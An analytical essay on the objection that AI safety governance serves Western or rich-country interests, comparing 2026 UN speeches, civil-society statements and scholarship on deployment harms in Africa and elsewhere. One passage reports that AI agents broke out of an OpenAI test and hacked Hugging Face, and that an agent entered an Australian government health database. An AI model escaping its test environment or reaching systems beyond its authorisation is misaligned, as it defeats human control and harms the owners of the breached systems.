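# The objection that AI safety governance advances a Western, rich-country agenda

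## What the objection claims and what it is aimed at

AI safety governance is the set of summits, testing bodies, agreements and laws through which governments try to stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Officials, scholars and civil society groups from developing countries object that its international side follows a Western, rich-country agenda. They argue that the few countries where companies build and researchers study the most advanced systems decided what the world should fear, and made catastrophe the top priority, ahead of economic development, access to the technology and the harms that AI already does.

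People who make this objection want different things. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement to a UN meeting in Geneva, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and help building AI capacity. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two civil society coalitions wrote to the same meeting to call for a "Global South-led AI paradigm". A rich government could meet the first demand with money without doing anything to meet the second.

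### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments adopted a similar definition in the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The threshold rises as models improve, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 does not count now.

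Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, a mass cyberattack or a system that people can no longer control. Present harms are the damage AI already does, through such things as a welfare system that wrongly cuts off a claimant, surveillance, fraud, job loss or a chatbot that fails in a neglected language. The two categories overlap. For example, governments at Bletchley named cybersecurity among the areas where frontier models worried them most, and three years later Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, listed cyberattacks among the real-world harms that expert reports describe.

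A related distinction is between model risk, which comes from what a model can do, and deployment risk, which comes from how institutions and societies use it. A model that can help design a pathogen carries model risk wherever it runs, while a mediocre model that a ministry uses to decide who gets food aid carries mostly deployment risk.

The Global South is a political grouping of developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Some writers prefer the term "Global Majority" for much the same group. The governments of these countries often disagree. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Argentina's president argued against regulating AI in advance, in the same week that the Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister backed the UN's new forum on the subject.

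Neither "Western" nor "rich" describes the objection's target well. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are rich without being Western, and all three run AI safety institutes. China is not Western, and its average income is far below theirs, but it is one of the two countries that dominate the technology. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN estimate that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. Some critics therefore include China in the complaint. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), a post on an academic blog, Emrys Schoemaker criticizes US-led, Chinese-led and UN-led models of governance alike, arguing that all three narrow the choices of states with little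 capacity. "Rich" is probably the better word for the countries that set up the safety institutes. If the complaint is about control of the technology itself, it applies to a much smaller group of two countries and a handful of companies.

### What each body can decide

In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The New Delhi summit was the first in a Global South country. The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

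A summit can produce a declaration and announcements but cannot oblige anyone to act. A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. Fortune (2026) judged the New Delhi meeting strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments.

The summ​its' agenda has also changed considerably since 2023. Participants in Paris signed a text on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists secure and trusted AI as one of seven themes, alongside others such as skills, energy efficiency and wider access to computing resources. The complaint that the summits dwell on catastrophe is therefore stronger against Bletchley than against New Delhi.

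An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and failures. The United Kingdom and the United States each created one in November 2023. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since October 2026.

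In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union promised to cooperate on the science of testing. A network of institutes grew out of that promise. According to the UK government, its members dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is the only African country among its ten members. The network's main product so far is advice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, describes a first joint guidance document for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. The same page includes a paper from Singapore's institute on how to test whole AI systems, not just models,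 in realistic settings, which suggests some interest in deployment risk.

The network cannot approve or block a model. Any such power lies with national or European authorities and varies widely. Tanner and colleagues explain that in the United States, an executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. The European Union has gone further, and its AI Office, a member of the network, can demand information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, run its own evaluations and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

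The UN General Assembly later created two bodies, in August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) sets out their powers. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. It publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. Its members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines (United Nations, 2026).

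The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that is open to all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society. The co-chairs write a summary of the discussions. The first meeting was in Geneva in July 2026, and the next will be in New York in May 2027, after which the General Assembly may decide whether the arrangement continues. Neither body covers military AI. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, welcome the forum's breadth in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), but point out that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn its discussions into enforceable commitments.

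So the bodies with the widest membership have the least contact with actual models, and the institutes that test models belong to a much narrower group. None of the international bodies can yet stop a company from releasing anything, though that could change. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before deployment, common standards and a study of a possible international institution. Jahangir and Hendrix report that 22 leaders supported it at launch. If such an institution had real powers, it would matter more who designs it.

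### Four claims in one objection

The objection contains at least four separate claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

The priority claim is that focusing on catastrophic risk draws attention away from development and present harms. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and spoke of what AI could do for health care, farming and schools. Nigeria attended the Bletchley summit. Someone who agrees with Shettima could think that Nigeria is sufficiently represented in such meetings but that the participants keep choosing the wrong subject.

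The authorship claim is that a few rich countries and companies write the rules for everyone. This is a complaint about procedural legitimacy, meaning the right to make rules that comes from how they are made, including who had a say. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the same session that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape." Her statement is compatible with ranking catastrophic risk first, since a person could want the strictest possible limits on frontier AI and still want Barbados to help draft them.

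The access claim is that safety measures keep useful technology from poorer countries. Pakistan's government has raised this worry while accepting that frontier AI poses a danger. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said the government took seriously the calls to "pace" frontier AI, or deliberately slow its development, but added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." The usual proposed answer is benefit-sharing, which gives countries that do not build frontier AI a share of its gains through money, computing power, model access or skills.

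Aneja and Gupta criticise the Western countries that have dominated AI forums, and they want frontier companies to face enforceable rules. But they reject the assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself, and ask who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads. On their view, a fund that provides cheap model access could make matters worse, while a government that demands more access would call the same fund a success.

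The interest claim is that the safety agenda serves the power or profit of those who promote it. Its supporters can quote NIST (2026), the parent agency of the American institute, CAISI, which wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. A reader can conclude from this that the institute works for its own country and still think that its tests are good and the dangers are real.

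In the week of those UN speeches, President Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). This is also a problem for the interest claim if the catastrophic-risk agenda is supposed to serve American power. A defender of the claim can answer that the agenda benefits companies or particular agencies, but then has to identify them.

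### The universal-risk reply

The standard answer to the objection is that frontier AI risks threaten every country, so limiting them serves everyone. A pathogen designed with a model's help, for example, would not stay in the country where the model was trained. Governments at the Bletchley summit called many AI risks "inherently international in nature".

One reply to the priority claim is that if an AI-assisted pandemic would kill people in Dhaka as readily as in Boston, catastrophic risk is Bangladesh's problem too, whoever raised it first. This reply is serious but incomplete, because a danger can threaten everyone and still be a lower priority for a poor country's budget than clinics or electricity.

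The universal-risk reply is much weaker against the other three claims. Mottley argued that because AI will affect every state, every state should help write the rules, so the reply's premise, if anything, supports the claim about authorship. The reply can justify keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation, but it doesn't settle who should hold that capability or what the excluded countries should receive. It also does little to answer the claim about interests, because a policy that protects everyone can still enrich its sponsors.

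### What could count as evidence

Speeches and statements show who makes a claim and how they phrase it, but they are weak evidence that the claim is true. They can also mislead about whose view they represent. In the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups ranked safety first.

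The priority claim is about displacement, so supporting it requires evidence that attention to one subject reduced attention to another. Counts of money and agenda items can reveal an imbalance, but the imbalance may have another cause. Experiments can test for displacement more directly, by showing one group of people warnings of catastrophe and checking whether they care less about present harms than a group that saw no warnings. Tests of AI models in neglected languages can reveal whether safety work has left particular populations unprotected. Data on who would suffer most from pandemics, cyberattacks and similar disasters could strengthen or seriously weaken the universal-risk reply.

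Counts of seats and signatures can settle much of the factual part of the authorship claim, which is about who writes the rules. Whether it is wrong for them to do so is a question for political theory, and the answer depends on whether a rule against a shared danger needs the consent of every country that must live with it.

Case reports matter most for the access claim because they can show whether anyone in a poorer country lost something when a government or company withheld a model, chip or service and gave safety as the reason. Earlier treaties on dangerous technologies offer a comparison, since they record what poorer countries got in return for accepting limits. Spending by today's AI funds helps show whether benefit-sharing has gone beyond promises.

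The interest claim is the hardest to test, because people rarely record their motives. An investigator can ask who gains from a rule, and whether its sponsors still support it when it works against their interests. The same questions apply to governments and companies that invoke development and inclusion while resisting oversight of their own systems.

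## What governments and civil society groups have said

Many of the speeches that raised the objection were given in one week in September 2026, when national leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the main debate, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

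On 23 September the Security Council also held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France called the meeting while Council president.

The danger was already real by then. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a test at the American company OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode as the Assembly opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

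Here is how nine governments' statements from that week match the four claims. Four of them match none.

| Government | Position in September 2026 | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | AI should serve health care, farming and schools, and fear should not hold it back | Priority |
| Barbados | Every state should help write the rules | Authorship |
| South Africa | Africa should have a stake in the rules and do more with its own minerals | Authorship |
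| DR Congo | Developing countries should help write standards and receive help building capacity | Authorship |
| Pakistan | Humans should stay in control, but slowing AI should not lock other countries out | Authorship and access, with a hint of interest |
| Bangladesh | Developing countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access | None strictly; a request for benefit-sharing |
| India | Each country has a right to develop its own models | None strictly; a defence of national autonomy |
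| Türkiye | Countries should agree a UN convention on AI | None |
| Argentina | Governments should not regulate AI in advance | None; an objection to regulation as such |

### Nigeria and the priority claim

Vice President Kashim Shettima's remark about "paranoia" is the bluntest version of the priority claim. He was reading an address for President Bola Tinubu that covered many subjects besides AI. Tinubu (2026), in *Full Text*, demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council, arguing that Africa "cannot continue to fill the Council's agenda while remaining absent from its permanent membership." NigerianEye's *AI safety, climate finance, UNSC seat… key takeaways from Nigeria’s UNGA address* (2026) reports that Shettima also asked for climate finance, technology transfer and cheaper loans, and complained that debt payments take money from schools, hospitals and infrastructure.

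This makes the priority claim easier to understand. A government with those problems has many urgent uses for money and diplomatic attention, and has reason to see AI mainly as a tool that might help solve some of those problems.

Shettima defended the claim by comparison with a knife, which can take a life in an attacker's hands and save one in a surgeon's. What matters, he said, is the user's purpose and judgment. That is a fair description of much deployment risk, but it fits the Security Council's subject less well. A knife does nothing until somebody picks it up, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone beyond the limits of their test. The comparison also leaves out the problem of who gets access. Once anyone can download a model that could help design a pathogen, its developer cannot choose who uses it.

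Jahangir and Hendrix report that Shettima acknowledged people could use AI "to wage war", so he was arguing about emphasis, not denying that AI is dangerous. Their excerpt contains no example of displacement, such as a health programme that lost funding because donors had turned to catastrophic risk.

### Who should write the rules

The claim about who writes the rules was more common. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere." According to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, she also objected to developing countries receiving standards they had not adequately helped to create. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said in the General Assembly that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules".

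These demands differ in how much they would require. Lamola spoke of Africa as a whole, so a strong African delegation in a fairly small negotiation might satisfy him. Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, which probably requires a forum with universal membership. Wagner's standard of adequate participation lies somewhere between the two and could mean anything from a consultation to a veto.

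The reasons also differ. Lamola tied AI to Africa's mineral resources and called for "beneficiation", or processing minerals at home before exporting them. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. Their argument is partly about fairness, since people who supply an industry's materials can reasonably ask for a share of its gains, and partly about bargaining power. It doesn't apply to countries without such minerals, but Mottley's argument, that AI will affect every state, covers them too.

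Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, and that decisions about managing them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He wanted open forums with universal participation under the UN. Dar accepted the main premise of the universal-risk reply and used it to support the authorship claim. Someone who relies on that reply but rejects his argument would seem to need another reason for keeping the decisions among a few governments.

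### Access and gatekeeping

Many speakers asked for more access to AI, but few blamed safety measures for limiting it. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access to modern technologies. Suminwa said, "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide", and backed a proposed UN fund for building AI capacity. Leaders of rich countries can make similar appeals. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits.

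The shortages behind these requests mostly predate AI safety policy. A clinic's lack of reliable electricity, for example, is not caused by testing AI for dangerous capabilities in London. Rahman and Suminwa were asking for benefit-sharing, and their case for it would be just as strong if nobody had proposed limits on frontier AI.

Dar argued the access claim in more detail than the line about "gatekeeping" suggests. He said the foremost priority was to keep human judgment and control at every stage of AI development, and that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of future capabilities. But he warned that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back, existing gaps would grow, and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of "technological exclusion".

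Whether Dar's prediction comes true depends on the kind of limit. If the leading companies stopped training larger models for six months but kept selling access to the current ones, Pakistan would lose little in the short run, and its developers might catch up slightly. If the companies kept training but sold their best models only to customers in allied countries, his prediction would come true. Governments could call either policy "pacing", but his warning is not an argument against a slowdown that applies to everyone.

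Dar also came close to the interest claim, but he described exclusion as a possible result of a safety agenda, not its purpose. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was less cautious, and said that giving governments control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create." He was objecting to government in general, though, so his complaint would apply to regulators in Buenos Aires as much as those in Brussels.

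### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments had discussed many of these issues two months earlier in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE. Only 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the complaint about narrow membership applies much less to the Geneva meeting.

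Attending does not guarantee influence, however. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the session on AI's opportunities and implications at the same time as the one on bridging AI divides, so a small delegation with one AI specialist would have had to choose between them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by calling for both far-reaching worldwide controls on AI and greater access for the billions of people who cannot use it, according to a UN report in allAfrica (2026). The objection presents these goals as conflicting. Guterres said that any future agreement had to put safety first, especially for children.

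The fullest official version of the objection in Geneva came from the South Centre. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) opens with the priority claim: for the Global South, AI is "first and foremost a development issue." The organisation then made seven requests, which in shortened form are:

1. Treat data for training AI as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others use it and share the gains.
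2. Expand financing for AI infrastructure, including through a proposed Global Fund on AI.
3. Strengthen capacity-building partnerships, including those between developing countries.
4. Make knowledge-sharing and technology transfer mandatory, and pair them with technical assistance.
5. Promote open-source AI, so that countries can adapt it to their languages and avoid depending on one supplier.
6. Aim for national rules that work together, not for identical rules.
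7. Enable developing countries to take a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

Most of the list is about resources. The authorship claim appears in the seventh request and, in a stricter form, earlier in the text, where the South Centre says discussions of AI governance will be legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice. The text doesn't mention pandemics, loss of control or frontier models. The South Centre doesn't reject safety work, though, and asks for a part in designing safety tests and for help building institutions that can run them.

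Some of the requests could still conflict with limits on frontier AI. Anyone can download and change an open-source model, which is useful if the model gives farming advice in Wolof but dangerous if it can help make a pathogen. The South Centre did not distinguish between these cases. Mandatory technology transfer poses the same problem. The request about national rules might be easier to reconcile with such limits, because countries could keep different laws while accepting the results of one another's safety tests. A compulsory global minimum standard would leave less of the "policy space" the South Centre wants to preserve.

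### The civil society statement

Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, took a harder line in Geneva, describing the current course of AI as neocolonial, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' summary of their joint statement. They wrote that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in the Global South supply low-paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They also complained that the many AI summits had failed to deal with any of this.

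The coalitions want the UN's Dialogue to commit to five things:

- an end to "AI extractivism", their term for taking labour and resources from the South without a fair return
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which every country has duties but richer and more responsible countries have heavier ones
- action against corporate impunity in the data and AI industries
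- data rules that serve global equity
- public investment in computing power for the whole world

This statement makes the strongest claim about interests in either city, but the claim is about the AI industry. The coalitions did not accuse people who worry about catastrophe of doing so for profit. Their demand to end corporate impunity would mean tighter rules for frontier companies, so someone mainly concerned about catastrophic risk might support it. The climate principle could also lead to tighter rules, since the countries and companies that build frontier AI would have to accept the strictest duties.

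The coalitions also go further in their criticism than most governments. Rahman and Suminwa wanted their countries to join the AI economy on better terms, while the coalitions described "deep dependencies" on infrastructure that the South does not control. Cheaper access to an American or Chinese model would help countries join on better terms, but it could also deepen their dependence.

### What the Geneva co-chairs recorded

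*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office (ODET), lists four areas of emerging agreement that López and Tammsaar identified in their summary. Delegates broadly agreed that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone", and that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop and govern AI. They also agreed that human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life, and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

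None of the four areas mentions catastrophic risk or frontier models, although Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists safety among the meeting's themes. Catastrophic risk therefore did not displace development in the conclusions of the UN's largest forum on AI. This is evidence against a broad version of the priority claim, but not against a version limited to Bletchley or the safety institutes.

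Delegates may still have been interested in frontier risk. Co-chairs who look for agreement tend to leave out contested topics, and the United States had made its hostility to global AI rules clear. Most of the non-government groups in the earlier consultations had also ranked safety first. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups praised the co-chairs' work but listed gaps in the discussion and recommended a more inclusive and rights-based second meeting.

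### Disagreements within the Global South

The governments that want a larger role disagree on how to use it. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and called for a UN convention, which would bind the countries that ratified it. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, instead promised no regulation in advance, limited liability for companies that use AI agents, and tax incentives.

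India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the right of each nation to shape its own AI "ecosystem" according to its own goals and priorities. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. A convention that set only a few common limits could be compatible with that right, but a detailed one probably would not be.

Dar wanted safeguards on frontier AI and universal participation in designing them, but he also praised the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Chinese initiative that Pakistan joined as a founding member. These positions are consistent if Pakistan expects a real say in that organisation. His praise is still slightly at odds with his complaint about a handful of capitals.

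Rich countries do not form a single opposing side either. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told the Security Council that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance". Erdoğan's position on a binding global treaty was further from Washington's than Milei's was.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

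Finland and Norway published their appeal on frontier AI on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of those countries are European, not counting Türkiye.

Two of the leaders, William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, head African governments. They are the only signers at launch whom almost everyone would place in the Global South. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan also signed, as did the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Those four countries belong to the Global South under some definitions but not others, and the two Gulf states are rich. The list had no signers from Latin America, South Asia, Nigeria or DR Congo.

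Support has grown somewhat since then, to 26 countries by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and about 30 by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Perspektif notes that, as of September, the signatories did not include the United States and China, which dominate the technology, or the United Kingdom, which hosted the first safety summit. Nigeria's absence is therefore weak evidence of hostility.

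The signers asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. The text is not binding and does not specify those thresholds or who would vote on them.

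The document was evidently written with the objection in mind. It says governments must strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI." That promise appears in the introduction but is not one of the three numbered requests. The closest request is for every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This would help Kenya test a model but would not give it the model, the computing power to run it or money to pay for either.

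South Africa's position is the most informative because its government evidently sees no contradiction between taking frontier risk seriously and objecting to who manages it. President Ramaphosa signed a call for controls on frontier AI, and three days later Foreign Minister Lamola asked the UN General Assembly for an African stake in the rules. Türkiye also signed the call while asking for a convention open to all UN members.

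### How much weight the speeches can bear

Speeches and signatures are good evidence of what governments are willing to say in public, and they refute some generalisations about the Global South. Dar's speech and the signatures of Ruto and Ramaphosa contradict the claim that it dismisses frontier risk, and Milei's speech contradicts the claim that it wants strict global rules.

Selected statements are weaker evidence of how common each view is. Jahangir and Hendrix selected 11 governments, including Japan and South Korea, although 128 delegations raised AI. Journalists also tend to quote the sharpest line, so the word "paranoia" was reported more widely than what more cautious delegations said about skills training. Researchers can reduce this selection bias by coding every speech in a large set.

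A government's private priorities are harder to discover. Neither a speech nor a non-binding signature commits a government to much, and some leaders may have tactical reasons to talk about inclusion. Ramaphosa's signature and Lamola's speech don't show whether South Africa's government would choose a strict testing regime that it did not help design over a weaker one that it did. Budgets and negotiating positions would be a better guide.

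Leaders' statements also don't measure public opinion. Shettima said "we" on behalf of more than 200 million Nigerians, but his speech doesn't show how many of them worry about AI. Civil society coalitions' statements don't measure it either, since their members chose to join and the public didn't elect them.

A sincere and popular claim can also be false, so Dar's prediction about badly designed limits still has to be checked against actual restrictions.

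## The scholarly case in its strongest form

Researchers have explained the reasoning behind the objection more fully than speeches usually do. Their work contains at least three serious arguments: that safety tests miss many of the harms AI does in Africa, that institutions in rich countries define "safety" too narrowly, and that the study of human extinction rests on the values of a small group. Several of the people who make these arguments want more work on frontier AI, so a politician who wants to reduce that work can't easily claim their support.

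### What a model test cannot detect

The distinction between model risk and deployment risk comes from Liz Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a research organisation, and serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. International safety testing concentrates on what models can do, such as deceive people, assist a biological attack or act without human control.
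2. Many of the harms AI does in African countries depend on the institution that uses it and on whether people can challenge the result.
3. A test of a model's abilities cannot detect a harm that depends on those surroundings.
4. So a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do serious harm once an institution adopts it.

Suppose two governments buy the same model to screen welfare claims, and it wrongly rejects 2% of valid ones. A rejected claimant might lose a few weeks' money in a country with a working appeals office, but the same error could leave a family with nothing in a country without one. Testing the model would not reveal this difference, so the third step holds for this kind of harm. Orembo's own examples include an automated welfare system with no appeal, credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, and a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically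 refuse.

Another of her examples fits less well. She reports that the UN's scientific panel highlighted machine translations that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". This is a fault in the model, and a tester who spoke the language could find it before release. Developers and institutes could therefore fix some of the problems she describes by testing in more languages, but the rest require someone to inspect ministries, lenders and hospitals, which an AI safety institute in London is badly placed to do.

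The claim that testing concentrates on models is largely accurate, although Singapore's institute has worked on testing whole systems. Orembo gives examples but no count, so it is harder to say how much of the total harm in Africa comes from deployment. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), written by 25 researchers and practitioners, collects more cases. Ugandan police, for instance, said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear the government will use the cameras against its critics. More accurate cameras could make that problem worse.

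The obvious reply to Orembo is that people can measure one risk without denying another, just as engineers can crash-test cars without claiming that drunk drivers are harmless. She would probably agree, since she calls the concerns about frontier models "legitimate". Her complaint is stronger if officials mistake a passed test for proof that a system is safe in general, or if nobody measures deployment risk.

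She does write of systems "certified as safe" in one part of the world, but none of the international bodies certifies models. There is better evidence that too few people measure deployment risk. Segun and colleagues cite an index in which only 11 of the 41 African countries covered showed activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The index's data end in November 2023, so they exclude later work such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework.

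Orembo wants the African Union to host a regional safety institute, because few of the continent's 54 countries could afford a sophisticated one of their own. The institute would pool scarce experts and draw on evidence from civil society groups, which often hear about failures first. She also wants African countries to be able to evaluate imported frontier models themselves. She is proposing more safety testing, which a government could adopt without cutting tests for pathogen or cyberattack risks.

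### Rules that depend on courts and newspapers

Orembo also argues that rules requiring companies to disclose information depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and a press and civil society able to expose failures. In a favourable case, a company publishes a report on its credit-scoring system, a journalist notices that it rejects most market traders, a regulator investigates and a court orders compensation. The report protects traders only because other people act on it. Such rules also depend on formal jobs that generate records. A trader who is paid in cash may have no documents to prove that a score was wrong.

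More laws alone would not solve this. According to Segun and colleagues, 36 of Africa's 54 countries already have data protection laws, but enforcement is still a problem.

Imported rules can also do harm. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024), an analyst at the American think tank New America, warns that a monitoring body with invasive reporting requirements might suit Brussels or Beijing but could threaten human rights or hold back start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília. LaForge's worry about officials with too much power is compatible with Orembo's about officials with too little, because a regulator in one country may be unable to discipline a foreign company but able to harass a local one.

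Orembo's point is a good objection to relying on disclosure alone, but it is weaker against some other safety rules. If a developer releases a model only after preventing it from helping to design pathogens, people in Nairobi benefit without any Kenyan court having to act. Weak institutions are therefore a reason to place more value on controls on the model itself, at least for dangers that developers can reduce before release. But Kenyans then depend on a foreign company, or on that company's government, to do the job properly, and the authorship claim is about that dependence.

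### Who decides what "safety" covers

Another argument concerns the definition of "AI safety." The term has no settled meaning, and governments and funders direct tests, money and summit time to whatever they think it covers. Institutions in rich countries have done most of the defining, so they have largely decided which harms count, and they may have left out harms that mostly affect other people.

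Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, made this case in *A new writing series* (2025), her introduction to a set of Brookings commentaries. She wrote that the dominant discussion reflects a Western way of deciding what counts as knowledge and favours "abstract future scenarios" over pressing harms to marginalised communities. She added that many of those communities, including Black, Indigenous and disabled people, live in rich countries. Her complaint is thus partly about wealth and status within countries, which the label "Western" obscures.

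Speakers at a webinar transcribed in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) confirmed that "AI safety" has no settled meaning. Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America has no clear definition of the term and that Spanish has no perfect translation for it. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies, who served on a UN advisory body on AI, said its members had no accepted definition even of AI. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains African safety researchers, defined safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher based in Australia, rejected that focus and said that AI safety is about "controlling present damage".

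Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) argued in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* for bringing the region into existing work on frontier risks. The table compares the changes they propose with those proposed by Segun and colleagues.

| Author | Region | Would add | Would give less attention to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okolo | Several | Research on how AI fails in local settings; benchmarks based on local exams | "Speculative existential risks" |
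| Kereopa-Yorke | Oceania | Data centres' use of energy and water; Indigenous knowledge and community consent | Control of future systems |
| Ramlal | Caribbean | Control over local data, economic resilience, culture, the environment | Nothing named |
| Levy Daniel | Latin America | Specific duties for companies | Nothing named |
| Chege | Africa | The effects of poverty, conflict and weak institutions | Nothing named |
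| Ee and Kraprayoon | Southeast Asia | Knowledge of local crime, safeguards in local languages, affordable defences | Nothing named |
| Segun and colleagues | Africa | Foreign influence, job loss, environmental damage, abuse of women and girls | Nothing named |

Only two of the seven would shrink the agenda. Kereopa-Yorke goes furthest, calling the AI safety movement a "technological theology" that pursues undefined futures while data centres drain the Pacific region's power and water. He says AI facilities take up to 6% of district water supplies. That would be a serious harm, but his objection seems to be to the AI industry rather than to people who study loss of control. They did not cause the harm, and many of them want companies to build frontier AI more slowly, which would probably mean fewer data centres.

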